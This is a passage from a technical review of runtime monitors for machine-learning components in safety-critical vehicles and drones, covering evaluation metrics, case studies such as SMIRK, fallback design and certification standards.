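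Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, take this precautionary view. They accept frequent rejection of fogged or noisy images because they expect such images to be rare. The argument is weaker for a car that drives in snow every day for three months. It also applies only to untested conditions. If the developers test the component in fog and find that it works, rejecting foggy images is no longer justified, but a monitor trained on clear images will still raise the alarm. The argument also doesn't address the 190 errors on normal inputs.

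### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of what a monitor does for the whole system. Let *S* be the average safety of what happens after an output, and *M* the average progress of the system's mission:

safety gain = *S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor)

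residual hazard = *S*(perfect component) − *S*(with monitor)

availability cost = *M*(without monitor) − *M*(with monitor)

In the simplest version, each accepted error counts as one unit of lost safety and each rejected correct output counts as one unit of lost progress. The perfect detector in the 10,000-output example has a safety gain of 0.015, a residual hazard of 0.019 and an availability cost of 0.035. The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored component, which is 0.034 here.

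Guerin and colleagues used this version to compare two monitors for a CIFAR-10 classifier, on a test that included images with altered brightness. One monitor checked for unusual features in the encoder of an autoencoder, and the other in the classifier itself. The autoencoder monitor had a larger safety gain (0.184 versus 0.074) but also a larger availability cost (0.304 versus 0.154). These figures imply that about 38% of its alarms fell on wrong outputs, while the classifier was wrong on 32% of all images. The other monitor's share was also 32%, so its alarms were no more informative than random ones.

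The simple version treats all errors as equally harmful, although mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is worse than confusing two speed limits. It also ignores what happens after the alarm. In a driving simulator, the researchers tested an emergency brake that relied on a pedestrian detector. Its monitor stopped the car when the image had too little contrast or when detections appeared implausibly. Over 53 runs with different image faults, they scored the same monitor by frames and by outcomes:

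| What the researchers counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured per frame, the monitor removed three-quarters of the hazard and raised few false alarms. It prevented half of the accidents over whole drives, but it also reduced driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm ended the drive.

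### Emergency landing for drones

A false alarm can also make a system less safe. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022), a drone has to find a place to land in a city. A segmentation network labels the pixels of an image taken from about 50 metres up, and the system ranks possible landing zones that appear free of roads, cars and buildings. The monitor checks the best zone first and moves down the list until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, which may be above a road.

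To save time, the network first processes a reduced-resolution version of the image. The basic monitor runs the network again on the full-resolution view of each candidate zone and rejects the zone if anything dangerous appears. A stricter version also rejects a zone if the network's output is ambiguous between a safe label and a dangerous one.

The researchers tested both on 70 images, unaltered and with five kinds of fault. They gave the final landing zone a hazard score of 1 if it contained anything unsafe and at most 0.5 otherwise, then measured how much each monitor reduced the average score. The table shows four of the six tests, with the basic monitor's figure before the stricter one's:

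| Images | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Reduction in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.6% / 89.6% | 10.5% / 18.7% | 0.144 / 0.122 |
| Altered brightness | 86.3% / 93.0% | 16.5% / 25.1% | 0.144 / 0.164 |
| Fog | 65.7% / 78.3% | 20.0% / 30.2% | 0.099 / 0.091 |
| Shifted pixels | 69.5% / 80.8% | 14.1% / 25.4% | 0.134 / 0.053 |

The stricter monitor caught more unsafe zones in every test, but it led to safer landings only when the brightness had changed. In the other tests, the harm from wrongly rejecting safe zones outweighed the benefit of catching more unsafe ones. A third method estimated the network's uncertainty from repeated runs. On unaltered images, adding it to the basic monitor raised the hazard reduction only from 0.144 to 0.148 and increased the monitoring time from 2 to 35 seconds per image.

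None of these monitors used an autoencoder, but the same trade-off would affect one that did. Reconstruction error would also be hard to use in this task because busy roads are normal in a city.

### Confidence and ensembles

Other signals measure something closer to the component's own errors. The simplest is the component's confidence, which requires no extra computation and depends on the actual output, but neural networks are often confident when they are wrong.

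An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. When the networks predict steering angles, the monitor's score is the variance of those angles. Dropout approximates an ensemble by running one network repeatedly with random units switched off each time, as Stocco and Tonella did. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both methods in the Udacity simulator with SelfOracle's VAE and with ThirdEye, a monitor based on maps of the image regions that influence the driving network.

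The test covered 265 failures. Some happened in extreme or moderate weather, and others in sunshine with faulty driving networks from mutation testing, a technique that introduces defects on purpose. With *P* for the share of alarms that were correct (precision) and *R* for the share of failures predicted (recall), the main measure was

F₃ = 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*)

which gives recall much more weight than precision. The table shows percentages averaged over predictions one, two and three seconds before a failure:

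| Monitor | F₃, extreme weather | F₃, moderate weather | F₃, faulty networks | F₃, average | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 78 | 94 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 37 | 92 |
| VAE (SelfOracle) | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 60 | 79 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | 24 | 88 |

The ensembles were clearly and statistically significantly better than the VAE overall. The ensemble of five was also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with the VAE's 12.8. Dropout's one-point lead over the VAE was not significant, and it depends on the weight given to recall, because dropout predicted more failures but a much larger share of its alarms were false.

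The VAE did well in extreme weather, where it beat dropout and the ensemble of five. It did worst with the faulty networks, which made wrong decisions about familiar images. It predicted 82% of those failures one second ahead, 49% two seconds ahead and 41% three seconds ahead. The late alarms probably came from the car's unusual view of the road as it drifted out of its lane.

The ensembles' advantage is less certain for two reasons. Grewal and colleagues reported each method at its best-performing threshold, which a developer could not identify without recorded failures. They also trained new driving networks for the ensembles, and these networks appear to have scored frames recorded while other networks were driving. The results with faulty networks therefore show that a group of sound networks can detect trouble, but not that a faulty network's own uncertainty would reveal its faults.

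A classifier's uncertainty cannot replace a test for unfamiliar data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* criticises treating uncertain cases as unfamiliar ones. A classifier may be uncertain about an untidy digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 even if such digits are typical of the training data.

### Activations and trained error predictors

Monitoring a network's activations can detect problems that are not visible in the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look valid and produce a confident output, even though the network's internal representation lacks the features its prediction needs.

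Dario and colleagues compared an activation monitor with two others on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted range. The other flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges, a much simpler test of unfamiliarity than an autoencoder. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The last column follows from the safety gain and availability cost:

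| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of alarms on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Activations | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

On these images, an alarm about image properties barely helped predict whether the output was wrong. In heavy artificial fog, the same monitor flagged 95% of the images and left a residual hazard of only 0.012. But 30% of the flagged outputs were wrong, compared with 29% of all outputs in that fog, so the monitor was detecting the fog rather than the errors. The activation monitor flagged 17% of the foggy images, and nearly half of the flagged outputs were wrong, but it left a residual hazard of 0.213. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduced availability too much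 for use in safety-critical systems.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026), the component was LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the lanes around a car. A frame counted as a failure if the average error of the matched lanes exceeded half a metre. Here the AUROC measures how well a score ranks failures above successes, instead of abnormal cases above normal ones:

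| Monitor | Trained on labelled failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Density of image features | No | 0.679 |
| Density of features in the bird's-eye view | No | 0.729 |
| Error predictor using the same bird's-eye features | Yes | 0.773 |
| Error predictor using both kinds of feature | Yes | 0.780 |
| Error predictor using only the lane map | Yes | 0.825 |

The density scores predicted errors better than chance, although the test frames came from the same collection as the training data. Using labelled failures improved the result. The component's output, which included the length, curvature and confidence of the predicted lanes, was the most useful information, and adding the internal features to it brought no clear improvement. The pattern was similar for a network that plans a car's path, where the AUROC was 0.868 with internal features and 0.924 with the car's motion, the driving command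 and the planned path. That comparison favours the output somewhat, because the researchers calculated the error from the same planned path. However, internal features also added no clear benefit for predicting closeness to other road users or contact with the road's edge.

*ReAP* (2026) monitors robots by combining a detector of failures already in progress with a predictor of the next action's risk. On stacking plates, its balanced accuracy was 0.900, compared with 0.893 for LogpZO, a flow-based measure of unfamiliarity from Xu and colleagues. On picking up a cube, ReAP scored 0.800 and LogpZO scored 0.632. A measure of unfamiliarity may therefore be nearly as good as a dedicated failure predictor on one task and much worse on another.

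### Turning the score into a probability of error

A reconstruction error of 0.06 does not mean that the output has a 6% chance of being wrong, and a conformal p-value of 0.01 does not mean that it has a 99% chance. The p-value describes how rarely normal cases score so high. The probability that an output is wrong, given a score *s*, is

P(wrong | *s*) = P(*s* | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(*s*)

Unlabelled normal data can show how scores are distributed on normal cases, but not how often the component is wrong or which scores its wrong outputs receive. If the developers replaced the component with one that is wrong half as often, every reconstruction error would stay the same. Mittag and colleagues add that disagreement within an ensemble is not a calibrated probability either.

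To convert the monitor's score into an error rate, developers need cases for which they know the input, the component's output and the correct answer. They compute the score for each case, group the cases into bins by score, and record the share of wrong outputs in each bin. Fitting a smooth curve instead of using bins requires fewer cases. For a steering network, developers first have to define a wrong output, for example as one that takes the car out of its lane within three seconds.

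The amount of data needed depends on how rare errors are. Estimating a 2% error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 750 independent cases, or 7,500 for ten such bins. Estimating a 0.1% error rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,000 cases per bin. Consecutive frames do not count as independent, so Advani and colleagues kept related frames together when they divided their data for training and calibration.

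The labelled cases must also resemble the inputs the system will receive. Suppose the 500 unfamiliar inputs in the earlier example all have similar reconstruction errors, but 250 come from fog, where 10% of outputs are wrong, and 250 from snow, where 50% are wrong. The calibrated probability of a wrong output is then 30%. On a day with only snow, the monitor would still report 30%, although half of the outputs would be wrong.

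Labelled data cannot include conditions that nobody foresaw. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that developers have no representative data from outside a component's intended scope. A calibrated error probability is therefore least reliable for the most unfamiliar inputs.

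## Using the monitor in a safety-critical system

A monitor can make a system safer even if its alarms predict errors imperfectly. The benefit depends on what the system does after an alarm and on whether the monitor tends to fail on the same cases as the machine-learning component it monitors.

### From alarm to fallback

The machine-learning component's output passes through decision logic, usually ordinary program code, before it reaches the controls. This code reads the monitor's score, may combine it with other checks, and either passes the output on or starts the fallback. It also determines when the component may take over again. If it returned control as soon as the score fell below the threshold, the system could switch back and forth when scores were near the threshold, so developers may require several normal scores in a row first.

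The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control software in the 1990s, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified one. Engineers work out the set of states from which the verified controller can still keep the system safe. The decision logic lets the unverified controller act only within that set, and switches to the verified one before the system leaves it.

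Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and the simple controller can only brake. With speed *v*, braking deceleration *a* and a delay *t* before the brakes act, the car can stop in time if

gap > *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 6 metres during the delay and 25 metres while braking, so the limit is 31 metres. If the logic switches before the gap shrinks to that distance, the car stops in time whatever the driving network outputs.

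A manifold monitor fits into the same structure but provides a weaker reason to switch. A high reconstruction error means that the camera frame is unfamiliar, not that the car is running out of room to brake. Developers can have the car brake when either condition holds. However, the distance rule works only if its measurements are right. In Cai and Koutsoukos's braking system, a rule that used the network's own distance estimates would switch too late in heavy rain, so the rule needs another source, such as radar.

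### How long an alarm takes

The time from a hazard to a safe state includes every stage in between. The table follows one alarm through a braking system like Cai and Koutsoukos's, using their results for five reconstructions per frame at 20 frames a second. Three figures are assumptions: the car's speed of 20 metres a second, the 0.2 seconds for the brakes to act, and the deceleration of 8 metres per second squared.

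| Stage | Time in seconds | Distance in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame | up to 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Scoring the frame | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Accumulating evidence | 0.99 | 19.8 |
| Applying the brakes | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| Braking to a stop | 2.50 | 25.0 |
| Total | 3.76 | 50.2 |

Accumulating evidence takes up most of the time before the car starts to slow down. An alarm on a single frame would save almost 20 metres but cause more false alarms. If the fallback were a driver who needed five seconds to react, the car would travel another 96 metres.

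The conditions that trigger an alarm can also weaken the fallback. This monitor was meant to detect heavy rain, and a wet road might halve the deceleration. Braking would then take 50 metres instead of 25. A safety argument therefore has to use the longest plausible time for each stage in conditions likely to trigger the alarm, instead of typical times on a dry road.

### Shared blind spots

An error is dangerous to the system if the component makes it and the monitor stays silent:

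undetected error rate = P(output wrong) × P(no alarm | output wrong)

If the component is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and the monitor misses 5% of those errors, the undetected error rate is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000 outputs. If the monitor misses 50% because it shares blind spots with the component, the rate is 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

Developers can underestimate the undetected error rate if they measure the monitor's miss rate on abnormal cases they chose themselves, then assume that it also applies to the component's errors. Suppose they measure a miss rate of 5%, but the monitor misses every error in a blind spot it shares with the component and 5% of the rest. If 47% of the component's errors fall in the blind spot, the monitor misses about 50% of all errors. If only 5% fall there, it misses 9.75%, so the undetected error rate is still almost double what the developers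 expected.

A monitor that runs as a separate network can still fail at the same time as the network it monitors. If both use the same camera, a camera fault affects both. They may also share a computer, in which case an overload delays both the output and the alarm.

Training the component and the monitor's autoencoder on the same data has a more mixed effect. If neither network has seen snow, the monitor may flag it, as intended. But the monitor may miss the component's errors on kinds of scenes that both networks saw in training. For example, if annotators overlooked people sitting by the road, the component may learn to ignore them, while the autoencoder learns that such scenes are normal.

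A monitor that uses a different sensor and method is less likely to fail along with the component it monitors. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report, lists redundancy, diversity, and mechanisms that detect a problem and switch to another system among its measures for controlling failures. However, only tests on the component's actual errors can show how often a given monitor and component fail together.

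### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If it relies on a monitor, it must include the monitor's miss rate on the errors that could cause harm. Suppose the monitor catches 95 of 100 errors, but only ten of the 100 could lead to a collision and all five misses are among those ten. The monitor's miss rate is then 5% overall but 50% on the errors that could lead to a collision.

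The safety case also has to account for the harm false alarms cause. Suppose a monitor prevents ten collisions over 100,000 hours of driving, but raises a false alarm every ten hours and makes the car brake hard each time. If one in 500 of those 10,000 stops leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes 20 collisions and makes the car less safe overall.

The monitor's most dangerous failures are those that look like normal operation. If its program crashes and the decision logic treats the absence of an alarm as approval, the component keeps running unmonitored. A common remedy is a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence starts the fallback. But if the camera freezes on an ordinary frame, the monitor will keep sending its heartbeat and scoring that frame as normal, so the system also needs to check that frames are changing and arriving on time.

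Finally, the fallback has to be safe wherever an alarm might occur. Stopping is reasonable on an empty road but not on a level crossing. A car that steers to the hard shoulder may not be able to detect it if a dirty lens caused the alarm. Some states may have no safe fallback, as with the drone that opens its parachute over a road. The designers then have to keep the system out of those states or show that such states are sufficiently rare.

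### SMIRK, a safety case with an autoencoder

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of an emergency braking system. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They restricted its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour.

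The team identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, which may be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking, and the driver cannot counteract that. The autoencoder is meant to prevent ghost braking.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network detects one, the image goes to a "safety cage", where the autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data and a set of rules checks whether the detection is physically plausible. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

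An alarm from this monitor prevents automatic braking and leaves the driver in charge. The monitor cannot catch a pedestrian the network misses, because it runs only after the network reports a pedestrian. A false alarm can also turn a correct detection into a miss.

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. Its error responded to major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but an unusual object had too little effect on the total. They therefore cropped the image to the area around the detection and stretched it to a standard shape. The autoencoder compresses this crop to 1,024 numbers, and the monitor rejects the object if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004. The team chose this threshold using abnormal examples, so that the number of images rejected roughly matched the number that showed cylinders.

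At close range, the reconstruction errors for pedestrians and cylinders overlapped, probably because the training data contained few close-up images. SMIRK's developers therefore switched off the check for objects less than ten metres away. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it, whatever later frames show.

A separate group of engineers tested the system on about 209,000 simulated images of a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in the training data. A detection counted as false if its bounding box did not overlap enough with a pedestrian.

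| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK's detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding the autoencoder brought them well below the limit by rejecting every cube and pyramid, but it also increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. For the last requirement, the specification allows up to 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, while the results use a limit of 3%. With the autoencoder, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

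Within 80 metres, the autoencoder removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, or nine correct detections for every false one. The ratio partly reflects the test data, in which 97% of the images showed pedestrians. All the correct detections it removed were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them (92%) were of the construction worker. The detector on its own had missed him in only 54 of about 67,600 images. The autoencoder probably removed so many detections of him because the three people in the training data wore casual or business clothes. On a real road, such a monitor could remove correct detections of road workers, who often stand in the carriageway.

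The full system did better in simulated drives. It braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker, and avoided 23 collisions. In the two remaining collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked in 13 scenarios with geometric shapes, or in 13 repeats with slightly altered settings. Even if all 26 drives were independent, this result would be compatible with ghost braking in up to 11% of such encounters.

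Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator limits the evidence, because nothing appears in a scene unless the developers put it there. The tests show that the autoencoder can reject cubes and pyramids, but they provide little information about whether it would reject animals, statues or pictures of people on the back of a lorry.

### Standards and guidance

Certification methods for conventional software assume that engineers can trace its behaviour to requirements and instructions. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by experts from the aviation, rail and car industries, explains that such tracing is difficult for machine learning because data determine most of a model's behaviour and the learning process involves chance. It identifies seven main challenges and discusses system-level measures under one of them, resilience.

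Guillaume Soudain of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the white paper and later wrote the agency's concept paper on machine learning. The second issue of the concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation to later guidance. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not yet definitive, and intends them as a basis for formal rules.

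Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise certification guidance as requiring a system to monitor its environmental conditions during operation and check whether they match the training distribution. Ordinary sensors and explicit limits can monitor conditions such as altitude, rain and light. A learned manifold is better suited to comparing camera images with the training distribution, because nobody can set limits for every pixel.

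Monitoring does not replace testing before deployment. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA's guidelines also require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD, with no critical gaps. If a monitor raised an alarm in an untested part of the ODD, it would reveal such a gap, but the gap would remain.

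EASA began turning this guidance into regulation in November 2025, when it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the consultation was to last three months and a second proposal was to follow in 2026.

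For road vehicles, the main new document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers both AI that performs a vehicle function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. A learned monitor is therefore within its scope if the safety case relies on it, and needs its own requirements, data and tests. The document also covers the period after deployment, including technical safety measures, field data collection, retraining and regular re-evaluation of the safety argument.

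Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project has to make its own argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not prescribe detailed product characteristics that would make it acceptable, because ISO considers this impossible given the range of applications and the speed of technical change. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) explains that developers must define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from the AI's errors and argue that these measures are effective.

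Hawkins gives the example of a traffic sign detector. Before the detector runs, another part of the system could reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show signs of camera damage, and a rejection could put the vehicle into a safe state. These checks resemble the simple tests that Dario and colleagues applied to runway images, and do not require an autoencoder. Hawkins also requires the detector to find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, which gives the decision logic several chances to recognise each sign, although these help less if the detector makes the same mistake in every frame.

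### Whether a monitor can support a guarantee

Advocates of monitoring argue that a monitored system can reach a level of assurance that its machine-learning component cannot reach alone. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that a perfect machine-learning model exists for any real-world application, and they list monitoring during operation among measures for safety-critical systems. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) regard detecting unfamiliar data as part of demonstrating safety throughout a system's life.

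One reason is that a component's error rate depends on where it operates. Bensalem and colleagues define the rate as

*G* = Σ 1[*N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] × *O*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs *x*. *N*(*x*) is the network's output, *f*(*x*) is the correct answer, and the bracketed term is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. *O*(*x*) is the probability of meeting the input in operation.

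Suppose a component is wrong on 0.1% of clear images and 10% of foggy ones. If 1% of images are foggy, the overall error rate is 0.2%. If the vehicle moves to a region where 20% are foggy, the error rate rises to 2.1%, and the earlier test result no longer applies. A monitor that rejected 90% of foggy images, whether or not the output was wrong, would reduce undetected errors to 0.28% of all images but would reject 18% of them.

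The opposing argument is that the monitor, like the model it checks, is a learned model that nobody has verified. Bensalem and colleagues observe that conventional software can be extremely reliable because engineers can specify what it should do, whereas machine-learning models lack such specifications and are too large for existing verification methods. Both problems apply to an autoencoder. Developers cannot define a normal road scene exactly, and a network that reconstructs its training data well can still fail on other inputs.

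Adding a monitor does not necessarily reduce testing. To show with 95% confidence that the undetected error rate is below 0.00005, developers need about 60,000 independent outputs without an undetected error. They could instead show separately that the component is wrong at most once in 1,000 outputs and that the monitor misses at most 5% of its errors. The second claim requires about 60 errors, all of them detected. At one error per 1,000 outputs, collecting 60 errors also takes about 60,000 outputs. Developers can get errors faster by adding artificial fog or noise, but the miss rate they measure then applies only to errors of that kind.

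A monitor can lower a system's error rate even if nobody can prove by how much, but certification depends on what developers can demonstrate. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees for systems with learned components. They propose working towards statistical guarantees that combine evidence about the component with evidence about the whole system.

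A simplex system can be proved safe without knowing a learned monitor's miss rate, because the proof depends on the verified controller, the switching rule and the accuracy of the measurements. Developers can add a manifold monitor as another trigger for switching to that controller without weakening the proof, provided that the controller is safe in every state where the monitor might raise an alarm. This approach works for hazards that engineers can express in measured quantities, such as distance and speed, but not for hazards that depend on what a camera image means, as when a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.
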